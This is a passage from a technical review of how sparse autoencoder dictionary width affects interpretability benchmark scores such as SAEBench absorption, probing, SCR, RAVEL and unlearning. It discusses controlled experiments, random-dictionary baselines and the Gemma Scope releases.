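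Otherwise it is 0. The benchmark averages over the tokens that the letter classifier gets right, then subtracts the average from 1 so that higher is better.

The limit of 10 can make a cleanly split concept look absorbed. Suppose $s$ latents share the S-tokens evenly, each active on a separate fraction $1/s$ of them and on nothing else, so no latent has absorbed another. The first $k$ latents have perfect precision and a recall of $k/s$, so their F1 score is $2k/(s+k)$. With 20 latents, the tenth still raises F1 by 0.046, so 10 latents qualify. They cover half the tokens, which score 0. On the other half, the active latent is not one of the 10, so $M$ is 0 and the score is 1, which makes the average 0.5. The table applies the same derivation, which uses the published settings, to other values of $s$.

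| Latents sharing the letter | Latents that qualify as main | Measured absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the 0.03 threshold is the limiting factor because each latent covers so few tokens that adding the second raises F1 by only 0.019.

Such extreme splits seem to be rare for first letters at common widths. In Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents, Chanin and colleagues found that one latent or at most a couple stood out for each letter. The limit is more likely to matter for much wider dictionaries and for concepts with many natural subdivisions.

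The definition of an absorbing latent has also changed. In the trial release, Karvonen and colleagues counted absorption only if the main latents missed the token and some other latent supplied at least 40% of the letter component. The current version has no such minimum, so it also counts partial absorption and small contributions from many latents. Some later work reports both kinds. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a fractional score and a stricter "full absorption" score, which requires the main latents to be inactive. Absorption scores from papers that use different versions are not comparable, even at the same width.

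It is also unclear how well the absorption metric works on tasks other than spelling. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak applied it to whether a word is capitalized. The version based on directions gave 0.12, against 0.03 for a random direction, and a version based on causal effects gave zero.

### Automated interpretability

For this metric, the benchmark draws 1,000 latents that are not dead on a sample of 2 million tokens. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent from passages that activate it. It then receives 14 new passages in random order and predicts from the description which ones activate the latent. Two are among the passages with the strongest activations, two are sampled in proportion to activation, and 10 are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a judge that always answered "no" would score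 10/14, or 0.71, on a latent that none of the random passages activate.

A sample of 1,000 latents covers about a quarter of a 4k dictionary and 1.5% of a 65k one. Sampling a smaller fraction doesn't bias the average, but the two dictionaries contain different populations of latents. Suppose a narrow dictionary has 4,000 latents with an average score of 0.80, and a wider one keeps them all and adds 60,000 that each respond to a particular word and average 0.90. The average rises to 0.89, although none of the original latents has become easier to interpret. A higher score in the wider dictionary could therefore mean that it has better latents for the same concepts, or just that it has more latents for concepts that are easy to interpret.

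Width also affects how often random passages activate a latent, because the average latent fires less often in a wider dictionary. At an L0 of 40, if activations were independent across tokens, a random 128-token passage would have about a 71% chance of activating the average latent in a 4k dictionary and an 8% chance in a 65k one. Real activations cluster, which lowers both figures. But unless the benchmark filters out activating passages, the mix of positive and negative cases shown to the judge still changes with width.

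Excluding dead latents also changes the population being scored, sometimes drastically, and the dead latents then do not lower the average. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients from an image-generating model, with K fixed at 32. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the share that ever fired fell from 73% to 14%, so the number of active latents grew only about sixfold while the nominal width grew 32-fold. The data covered a single concept, "monster", so a language-model SAE trained on varied text should use far more of its latents.

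### Loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning

Loss recovered is the simplest case, because the benchmark does not select any latents:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Only $H^*$ depends on the SAE, so width affects the score only by changing the reconstruction.

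RAVEL has no fixed budget either. It learns a mask that determines which latents to copy from one entity to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A wider dictionary gives the mask more freedom, since it has one entry per latent. But RAVEL trains the mask with two passes through 7,000 examples at every width, so a 65k mask has 16 times as many entries to learn from the same data as a 4k mask. RAVEL also leaves out the reconstruction error, because adding it back tended to lower the scores. A poor reconstruction can therefore lower an SAE's score here in a way that it doesn't in SCR.

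Unlearning does have a budget of 10 or 20 latents. The benchmark discards latents that fire too often on ordinary text, keeps those that fire most on hazardous biology text, and forces them to negative values whenever they activate. It tries 16 combinations of settings and reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous questions among the combinations that keep at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions. The cutoff for firing on ordinary text is 0.1% or 1%. At an L0 of 40, the average latent in a 4k dictionary is right at the 1% cutoff, while the average latent in a 65k dictionary is below both, so a much larger share of the wide dictionary's latents is eligible. The small budget probably matters less than in SCR, because pushing a few important latents can be enough to change behavior even if many others share the concept, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

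### Untrained dictionaries and image labels

Scoring random dictionaries of several sizes directly measures how much width contributes to a score by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. It compares TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at six widths from 128 to 4,096 latents. All but JumpReLU use a K of 32.

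The labels came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each label, the simplest version finds the latent whose on-off pattern across images has the highest F1 score. A second version allows up to three latents. It picks one that matches the label well, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another to match the rest. The label counts as detected if any of the chosen latents is active. The matching score is the average F1 over all labels.

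An untrained TopK SAE with random weights scored steadily higher as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both datasets and both image models. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score at each width:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}$$

They also tested whether the matched latents respond to the attribute itself. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their TAPAScore is the average change in the matched latents' on-off state when an attribute appears, minus the average change when one disappears. Untrained SAEs score close to zero on it. The table describes the curves for CLIP, mainly with up to three latents per label.

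| Design | Birds, corrected matching | Birds, TAPAScore | Scenes, corrected matching | Scenes, TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows matching | Rises, then levels off | Falls after 512–1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows matching | Rises, then levels off | Peaks at 2,048 |
| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls after 512–1,024 |
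| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, highest at 4,096 | Roughly level | Rises to about 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

For the Matryoshka SAE on scenes, the corrected score with up to 10 latents per label was 0.34 at a width of 256 and 0.40 at 2,048. On birds, TopK beat the other designs on matching at large widths because the matching scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka had peaked at smaller widths. How scores change with width also depends on the image model. With DINOv2, Matryoshka's TAPAScore on birds kept rising up to the largest widths.

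Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, but subtracting the random score may exaggerate the case for them, because chance matches do not simply add to real ones. Suppose a trained SAE has a latent that matches an attribute with an F1 of 0.6 at every width, while the best random match rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as width grows. The trained latent remains the best match, so chance adds nothing to the trained score, but the corrected score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. TAPAScore, which involves no subtraction, also falls with width for several designs, so the correction can't explain the whole decline. Overfitting may explain part of it on birds, where the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka on test images rose with width.

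The size of the chance effect doesn't carry over directly to SAEBench. The matching formulas select a latent and score it on the same images, so chance matches count in full, whereas SAEBench tests its probes on new texts.

### Partly random dictionaries on language models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used several SAEBench metrics on much wider dictionaries. They trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 32, which means 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

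- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions are random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives scores averaged over three runs of BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The runs use the same starting distributions as the paper's main experiments. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and a value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

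| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen and soft-frozen versions match trained SAEs, so good scores don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But none of these versions comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. Of these, the frozen decoder does best on probing and the soft-frozen one on RAVEL. In one-sided tests across layers, models and two architectures, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent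 probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three runs each, the tests may have missed some real differences.

They also write that probing scores can be "inflated by dictionary scale alone", because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each model has only one width (73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama), so the effect of width can't be separated from the effect of the model. Probing depends on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and only one of the three handicapped versions has an untrained encoder. That version, the frozen encoder, is the closest to a test of chance, and it has the lowest single-latent probing score in the table. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer by probing the activation's own coordinates directly, so choosing from 73,728 random latents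 apparently gave no advantage over choosing from 2,304 coordinates.

However, a dictionary can do well on probing without SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one for Gemma 3-4B from the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word predictions. On four text-classification datasets, its accuracy above chance was 92–100% of a trained SAE's. This dictionary is untrained but not random, because it comes from the weights of a trained model.

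Karvonen and colleagues trained 16k TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and, as a different kind of control, on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the real model were much better on probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability. The SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP, but Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into this because the underlying classifiers were less accurate on the random model.

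Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the right width is enough for an SAE to find the true features. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. The features they missed were the rare ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this second test, so the reconstruction score did not reveal how much they differed in recovering features.

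## Controlled experiments that change only the width

To isolate the effect of width, an experimenter has to train one architecture on the same activations at several widths and hold everything else fixed. This is difficult because L0 tends to change with width, and a wide dictionary may need more training than a narrow one. The SAEBench suite is the largest attempt, and two smaller studies use other approaches.

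### How the SAEBench suite isolates width

Karvonen and colleagues trained one SAE for every combination of architecture, width and sparsity on both layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The six sparsity levels are L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The SAEs share the same 500 million training tokens, token order, batch size and learning rate. The TopK SAEs with an L0 of 40 at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k therefore differ in width and very little else.

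Only TopK and its variants (BatchTopK and Matryoshka) hit their L0 targets exactly. The ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU and P-anneal SAEs control sparsity through a penalty and can miss their targets, so part of any width effect in these four designs may come from differences in sparsity.

To show trends, Karvonen and colleagues average the scores of all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 for each architecture and width. For the TopK variants, these should be the three SAEs with targets of 40, 80 and 160. For the penalty-based designs, an SAE's L0 can move into or out of the range as width changes, so the averages may cover different levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise using the averages to see how one architecture scales, not to compare architectures. Because the suite has only one SAE per combination of architecture, width and sparsity setting, it also gives no direct estimate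 of how much scores would vary between repeated training runs.

### Which scores rise and which fall

Karvonen and colleagues plot the width results, and the individual scores are in an online browser on Neuronpedia. The table gives the directions of change they report for Gemma-2-2B as width grows from 4k to 65k.

| Metric | Most architectures | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Rises | Rises |
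| Automated interpretability | Rises | Rises |
| Feature absorption | Gets worse | Gets slightly worse |
| SCR with 20 latents | Falls | Generally rises |
| Probing with one latent | Little difference | Little difference |

The rise in loss recovered is expected because more latents allow a better reconstruction at the same L0. It is less clear what the rise in interpretability means, because a wider dictionary contains more latents for narrow concepts, which are easy to describe.

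Results from a stricter test of interpretability weakly suggest that the rise may not be general. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a language model is given the description of a latent and must rank three passages by how strongly they activate it. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The ten highest-scoring SAEs include P-anneal SAEs for Pythia-160M at all three widths. For the best at each width, the model ranked the passages correctly 78.8% of the time at 4k, 78.8% at 16k and 76.5% at 65k. These SAEs were selected for their high scores, and their L0 rises from 23 to 38 with width, so they are weak evidence of a trend. But they show that a 4k dictionary can match a 65k one on this test.

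The clearest drawback of greater width is absorption, which gets worse in all seven architectures, as the toy models predict. The metric's limit of 10 main latents per letter probably doesn't cause this, because first-letter features rarely split into that many latents at these widths.

Most of this evidence comes from one layer of one model. Reconstruction follows similar trends in Pythia-160M, but Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns there for SCR, TPP, probing and absorption. They attribute the difference to the small model's weaker grasp of spelling, professions and demographics, and base their main conclusions on Gemma.

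The effect of width can also depend on the layer. In the December 2024 trial release, which used an older set of SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were strictly worse at probing in early layers of Gemma-2-2B and gave mixed results in later ones. Two papers could therefore correctly report different effects of width if one tested only an early layer and the other only a late one.

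### Why SCR falls with width

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting is the cause. If gender is split among more latents, switching off 20 of them removes less of the gender signal. Matryoshka SAEs would be less affected because their nested prefixes preserve general latents alongside the specific ones.

They also tested whether the limited budget explained the result by comparing 16k and 65k SAEs at budgets from 5 to 500 latents. They report that the designs without a hierarchy still did worse at 65k. This counts against the simplest version of their hypothesis. If the only problem were that gender had split into a few dozen clean latents, a budget of 500 should have been enough to remove it.

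Absorption, another possible cause they mention, fits this result better. Suppose a latent for "midwife" has absorbed part of the gender direction. Switching it off removes some of the gender signal, but also information about the person's profession, which the classifier needs. A larger budget removes more of both, so it doesn't necessarily raise the score.

The ReLU result is hard to reconcile with either explanation. If splitting or absorption lowers SCR in wide dictionaries, ReLU SAEs should be among the worst affected, because they have no nested prefixes and show more absorption than any other design in the suite. But according to the caption of the plot for this check, both ReLU and Matryoshka improve on SCR. The paper's text, however, describes Matryoshka as the only architecture that improves on disentanglement with scale. The two statements may refer to different ranges, since the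 text discusses widths from 4k to 65k and the plot covers only the step from 16k to 65k.

ReLU also has the lowest SCR scores in the suite and Matryoshka the highest, so a change in the same direction means something different for each. A very low score has more room to rise, and the ReLU SAEs' L0 may have shifted between the two widths. The plots can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The trial release is consistent with TopK SAEs scoring lower on SCR as width increases. Karvonen and colleagues found that smaller TopK SAEs were clearly better on SCR at low L0 and with a small fixed budget of latents. With budgets of up to 500 latents, wider SAEs still had no clear advantage. But in the audit, Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all, so the absorption result is probably firmer evidence that width can do harm.

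### The same data but not the same training

Every SAE in the suite trained for the same number of steps. The computation per step grows in proportion to the width, so a 65k SAE used about 16 times as much as a 4k one. Karvonen and colleagues state this limitation. Their results show the effect of widening a dictionary when the computation is allowed to grow with it, but not how best to use a fixed amount of computation.

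The wide SAEs may be less thoroughly trained despite the extra computation, because each latent has fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 40, 500 million tokens produce 20 billion activations, an average of about 4.9 million per latent in a 4k dictionary and 305,000 in a 65k one. The rare latents that a wide dictionary adds get far fewer than the average.

Karvonen and colleagues saved 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training and found that many metrics made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. A 65k dictionary needs about 200 million tokens to give its average latent as many activations as a 16k dictionary gets from 50 million. The suite's SAEs were trained on 500 million, so the 65k ones are probably not badly undertrained by this rough measure. Karvonen and colleagues still warn that small gains in a score can reflect large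 qualitative improvements, and that larger dictionaries may deserve longer training. They also released checkpoints of the 65k TopK and ReLU SAEs, so this could be tested directly.

More training would probably strengthen two of the trends. Reconstruction should improve most in the dictionaries furthest from convergence. Absorption increases with training time, according to the trial release, so a 65k SAE that has not converged may show less absorption than it would with more training. The effect on SCR is unclear.

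The shared learning rate raises a similar concern. If the best rate depends on width, using one rate for all three widths favors the width it suits best.

### What a score measures can change with width

Width can also change how the scores relate to one another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calculates rank correlations among the scores of 246 SAEBench SAEs. When it pools the SAEs, it first ranks them within each combination of model and width so that differences in scale don't produce the correlations.

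At a width of 4k, SAEs that reconstruct better tend to be less interpretable, with a correlation of −0.88 between loss recovered and automated interpretability. Across all widths the correlation is −0.66, and it weakens as width grows. The paper attributes this to small dictionaries having to sacrifice one for the other. Sparsity probably explains much of the correlation, because each group mixes SAEs with L0 targets from 20 to 640. A higher L0 improves reconstruction, and a lower one often helps interpretability.

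The paper then examines which SAE qualities TPP and RAVEL reward. Both are meant to test whether an SAE keeps concepts apart, so dictionaries with distinct, interpretable latents should score higher. The "separation" columns below use the product of an SAE's rank for having few near-duplicate latents and its rank for interpretability. The other columns use loss recovered.

| Width | TPP and loss recovered | TPP and separation | RAVEL and loss recovered | RAVEL and separation |
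|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.832 | −0.178 (not significant) | 0.983 | −0.453 |
| 16k | 0.755 | 0.152 (not significant) | 0.975 | −0.332 |
| 65k | 0.711 | 0.231 | 0.955 | −0.187 (not significant) |

At every width, both metrics mostly rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct. The intended signal appears only for TPP at 65k, and it is weak even there. The paper argues that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can remove or swap it, so reconstruction limits the score until the dictionary is wide enough. L0 is again a possible alternative explanation, because TPP, RAVEL and loss recovered all tend to be higher at high L0, and the correlations don't control for L0.

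Under either explanation, a higher TPP score at 4k is weak evidence that a design separates concepts. A design that loses on TPP at 4k and wins at 65k may not have become better at anything, since the score depends on somewhat different qualities at the two widths.

### What the added latents contain

Benchmark scores show that a wider dictionary behaves differently, but not which latents it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the latents themselves in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice as wide as the one before, and used 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty for each.

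| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

Between 6,144 and 98,304 latents, L0 barely changes, which makes these rows an unusually clean measurement of width. Sixteen times as many latents cut the reconstruction error by 30% and raised loss recovered from 0.965 to 0.980. The returns diminish: the first doubling in the table reduced the error by 18% and the last by 6%. (L0 also rose in the first doubling, which helped.)

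To find out where the improvement comes from, Leask and colleagues move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller SAE, measured by cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. If it is above 0.7, call it a reconstruction latent. Link it to every latent in the smaller SAE that passes the threshold, then swap each linked group for its counterpart.

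The 0.7 threshold is a shortcut, because testing every combination of latents would take too long. Adding a single latent below the threshold tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error, while adding one above it tended to increase the error because the stitched SAE then represented the same information twice.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) are novel relative to the smallest one. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest directions in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was evidently missing something that this latent captures.

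The other 879 latents all have a close match in a dictionary of 768, so some of them must share a match, which is consistent with feature splitting. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger SAE that closely resemble several latents in the smaller one. This suggests that the larger SAE has combined simpler concepts, as a "red triangle" latent combines a color and a shape.

Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so at this size, roughly half the benefit of doubling the width came from new information. Swapping groups of reconstruction latents usually reduced L0. Most individual swaps increased the error, although Leask and colleagues report that the swapping step reduced it on average.

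Random variation between training runs could also produce latents without a match, so Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The change in width therefore accounts for most of the novel latents in these SAEs. This result may not hold in other settings, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 30% of their features.

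In a second experiment, Leask and colleagues looked for combined concepts in a much wider dictionary. They trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE instead of on the language model's activations. The small SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

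The components also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. A wide dictionary therefore partly recombines what a narrow one contains. But the decomposition explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the other 45% could include details specific to each latent.

Stitching also works on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 32k latents, but there the similarity threshold separating novel from reconstruction latents is 0.4. The share of novel latents depends on this threshold, so it isn't comparable across models. The detailed counts also come from dictionaries with one or two latents per activation dimension, far fewer than in most benchmarked dictionaries.

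Novel latents should raise the accuracy of a single-latent probe, while latents that split an existing one should lower it. In line with this, Leask and colleagues found no consistent relationship between width and single-latent probe accuracy across eight datasets, a pattern they describe as "complex and dataset dependent". TPP tended to fall as the dictionaries widened, but not at every step. Sparsity is unlikely to explain that decline, because L0 was nearly constant over most of this range.

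### Unlearning in four language models

The effect of width may also depend on the model. Hatua and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT-2 on the authors' details, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time. They trained ReLU SAEs on every layer at five widths from 4K to 64K.

For each author, they ranked latents by how much more active each was on text about that author than on text about the others. They then suppressed the top 50, 100, 200 or 500, with the strongest suppression at the top of the ranking. Selectivity is the resulting increase in loss on the text to be forgotten divided by the increase on the text to be retained. A value of 1 means that the loss rises equally on both. The table gives averages over all layers with 95% confidence intervals.

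| Width | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 ± 0.08 | 2.55 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 3.08 ± 0.13 |
| 8K | 2.27 ± 0.08 | 2.60 ± 0.08 | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 3.57 ± 0.15 |
| 16K | 2.17 ± 0.10 | 2.62 ± 0.19 | 4.32 ± 0.28 | 4.35 ± 0.38 |
| 32K | 2.06 ± 0.11 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 5.18 ± 0.29 | 4.63 ± 0.29 |
| 64K | 2.03 ± 0.12 | 3.48 ± 0.86 | 5.52 ± 0.25 | 6.06 ± 0.38 |

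Selectivity rises from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and falls slightly in GPT-2 Small. Expressing width as an expansion factor doesn't remove the difference. At an expansion factor of 10.7, GPT-2 Small has a selectivity of 2.27, while GPT-2 Large reaches 4.32 at a similar 12.8.

The result for GPT-2 Medium depends on how selectivity is calculated. When Hatua and colleagues computed it from median perplexities (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), it went from 2.5 at 4K to 2.4 at 64K. With the same calculation, selectivity still rose in GPT-2 Large, from 1.6 to 5.0, and in Llama.

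A high ratio can also hide more damage to retained text. In Llama, by the median-based figures, the perplexity increase on the text to be forgotten grew from 8.2 at 4K to 132.7 at 64K, while the increase on retained text grew from 3.0 to 23.8. The wider dictionary was more selective, but it harmed retained knowledge about eight times as much. In GPT-2 Small, both increases shrank with width, from 94.3 to 18.3 on the text to be forgotten and from 42.1 to 10.3 on retained text. The strength of the intervention therefore changed with the width, and no comparison in the study holds it fixed.

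Hatua and colleagues suggest that wide dictionaries help when they assign different latents to the two kinds of text. They measured overlap as the number of latents active on both kinds divided by the number active on either. Across all live latents, overlap stayed at about 0.96 in GPT-2 Small and fell in the other three models, as the hypothesis predicts. The size of the drops fits the hypothesis less well. Overlap fell by almost the same amount in GPT-2 Medium (0.902 to 0.805) as in GPT-2 Large (0.902 to 0.801), though selectivity rose far more in GPT-2 Large. When selectivity in GPT-2 Large jumped from 1.10 to 4.32 between widths of 8K and 16K, overlap fell only from 0.891 to 0.871.

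Sparsity is the largest uncertainty. The main text describes the sparsity settings as the same at all widths, but the appendix gives a penalty that varies with width, and the study doesn't report L0. For the GPT-2 models, the coefficient is proportional to 1/width, so it is 16 times smaller at 64K than at 4K. The coefficient also multiplies the mean activation rather than the sum. If that mean is taken over all latents, as the formula suggests, the penalty per unit of activation falls by another factor of 16, making it 256 times smaller at 64K than at 4K. For Llama, the coefficient is fixed, so only the second factor of 16 applies.

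A weaker penalty normally allows more latents to be active, so the 64K SAEs may well have a much higher L0 than the 4K ones. The three GPT-2 models use the same penalty schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain why Small and Large respond differently. But the rise within GPT-2 Large could come from the extra width, the weaker penalty or both. Retraining the 64K SAEs with the penalty adjusted to match the L0 of the 4K ones would help separate the two effects.

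## Evidence from publicly released dictionaries

Dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of latents take a lot of compute to train, so most researchers who study large widths download SAEs trained by others. The main sources are Gemma Scope (2024), Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models, and its successor Gemma Scope 2 (2025) for the Gemma 3 models. Both go up to 1,048,576 latents (1M), 16 times the largest width in the SAEBench suite. But in these collections, other variables often change along with the width.

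### The widths in Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a release of more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and a few layers of a 27B model. The table lists the SAEs for the residual stream, the vector that each layer updates and passes to the next. Each combination of width and layer comes at several levels of sparsity.

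| Width | Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Layers of Gemma-2-9B | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | All | All | 4 billion |
| 32k | 12 | 20 | 8 billion |
| 65k | All | 20 | 8 billion |
| 131k | 12 | All | 8 billion |
| 262k and 524k | 12 | 20 | 8 billion |
| 1M | 5, 12, 19 | 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |

The release includes a feature-splitting series for research on width. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every doubling from 16k to 524k latents, with matching sparsity coefficients across widths. The 1M SAEs are not part of the series because they used a different range of coefficients.

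In the 9B series, wider SAEs reconstruct better at a given L0. Most of their latents also fire less often, but a small group still fires extremely often.

Even this series does not isolate width completely. The 16k SAEs trained on half as many tokens as the others. The training jobs also ran at different speeds, partly because the SAEs differed in width, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the jobs did not all use the same data or process it in the same order.

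### Why a fixed coefficient does not fix L0

The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ acts as a price: activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Fixing the price does not fix how many latents are worth activating, because that also depends on which latents the dictionary contains.

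Widening a dictionary can raise or lower L0 at the same $\lambda$. For example, let $\lambda$ be 0.04, and let an activation consist of four orthogonal parts with squared lengths of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A narrow dictionary with latents for only the first two parts activates both latents. A wider dictionary with a latent for each part activates all four, because each part's squared length exceeds $\lambda$. But if the extra width goes to a latent for the first two parts combined, that latent can replace the original two, leaving only one active.

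How much L0 changes with dictionary width varies between releases. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained with a single penalty, L0 rose over the first three doublings of width and then stayed roughly level. Lieberum and colleagues describe the SAEs trained with a $\lambda$ of 0.0006 in Gemma Scope's 9B series as having an L0 of about 50, which suggests that L0 changed little with width at that setting. Researchers should still check the L0 of each SAE they compare.

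Many users don't choose an L0, because software libraries offer a default SAE for each layer and width. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes these "canonical" versions as having an average L0 close to 100. Two default SAEs of different widths therefore have only roughly the same sparsity.

### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, address this problem by choosing a target $L^*$ for the number of active latents and penalising the squared distance from it:

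$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^*\right)^2$$

With $n$ latents active, the penalty for activating one more is now about $4\lambda(n - L^*)/L^*$. This penalty is zero at the target and rises beyond it, which keeps L0 near the target at any width. The match isn't exact, because at the target any latent that improves the reconstruction is still worth activating. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports an L0 between 10 and 20 for the SAEs it uses, which are the sparsest in the release, so some may have twice the L0 of others.

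The collection covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with 16k and 262k latents, and four layers per model have 16k, 65k, 262k and 1M latents, with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Google's documentation calls the middle widths 64k and 256k. For one combination of width and L0, McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs trained from different random seeds. Researchers can use these to estimate how much scores vary between training runs, though only at that width.

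Users still have to choose a width. Google's documentation for one of the models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 65k or 262k latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies instability in SAEs, uses 16k and 262k, the two widths available for every layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, which tests whether descriptions of latents still hold across languages, scripts and rewordings, uses 16k for its main analysis. It then varies width and L0 separately on the 27B model and finds the same pattern, so its conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the 16k dictionaries.

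Trends in Gemma Scope may not carry over to Gemma Scope 2, which keeps the JumpReLU design but adds a Matryoshka loss meant to limit absorption. The two releases also differ in language model, training text and sparsity penalty, so a comparison between them would not isolate the effect of the added loss.

### SAEBench scores up to 1M latents

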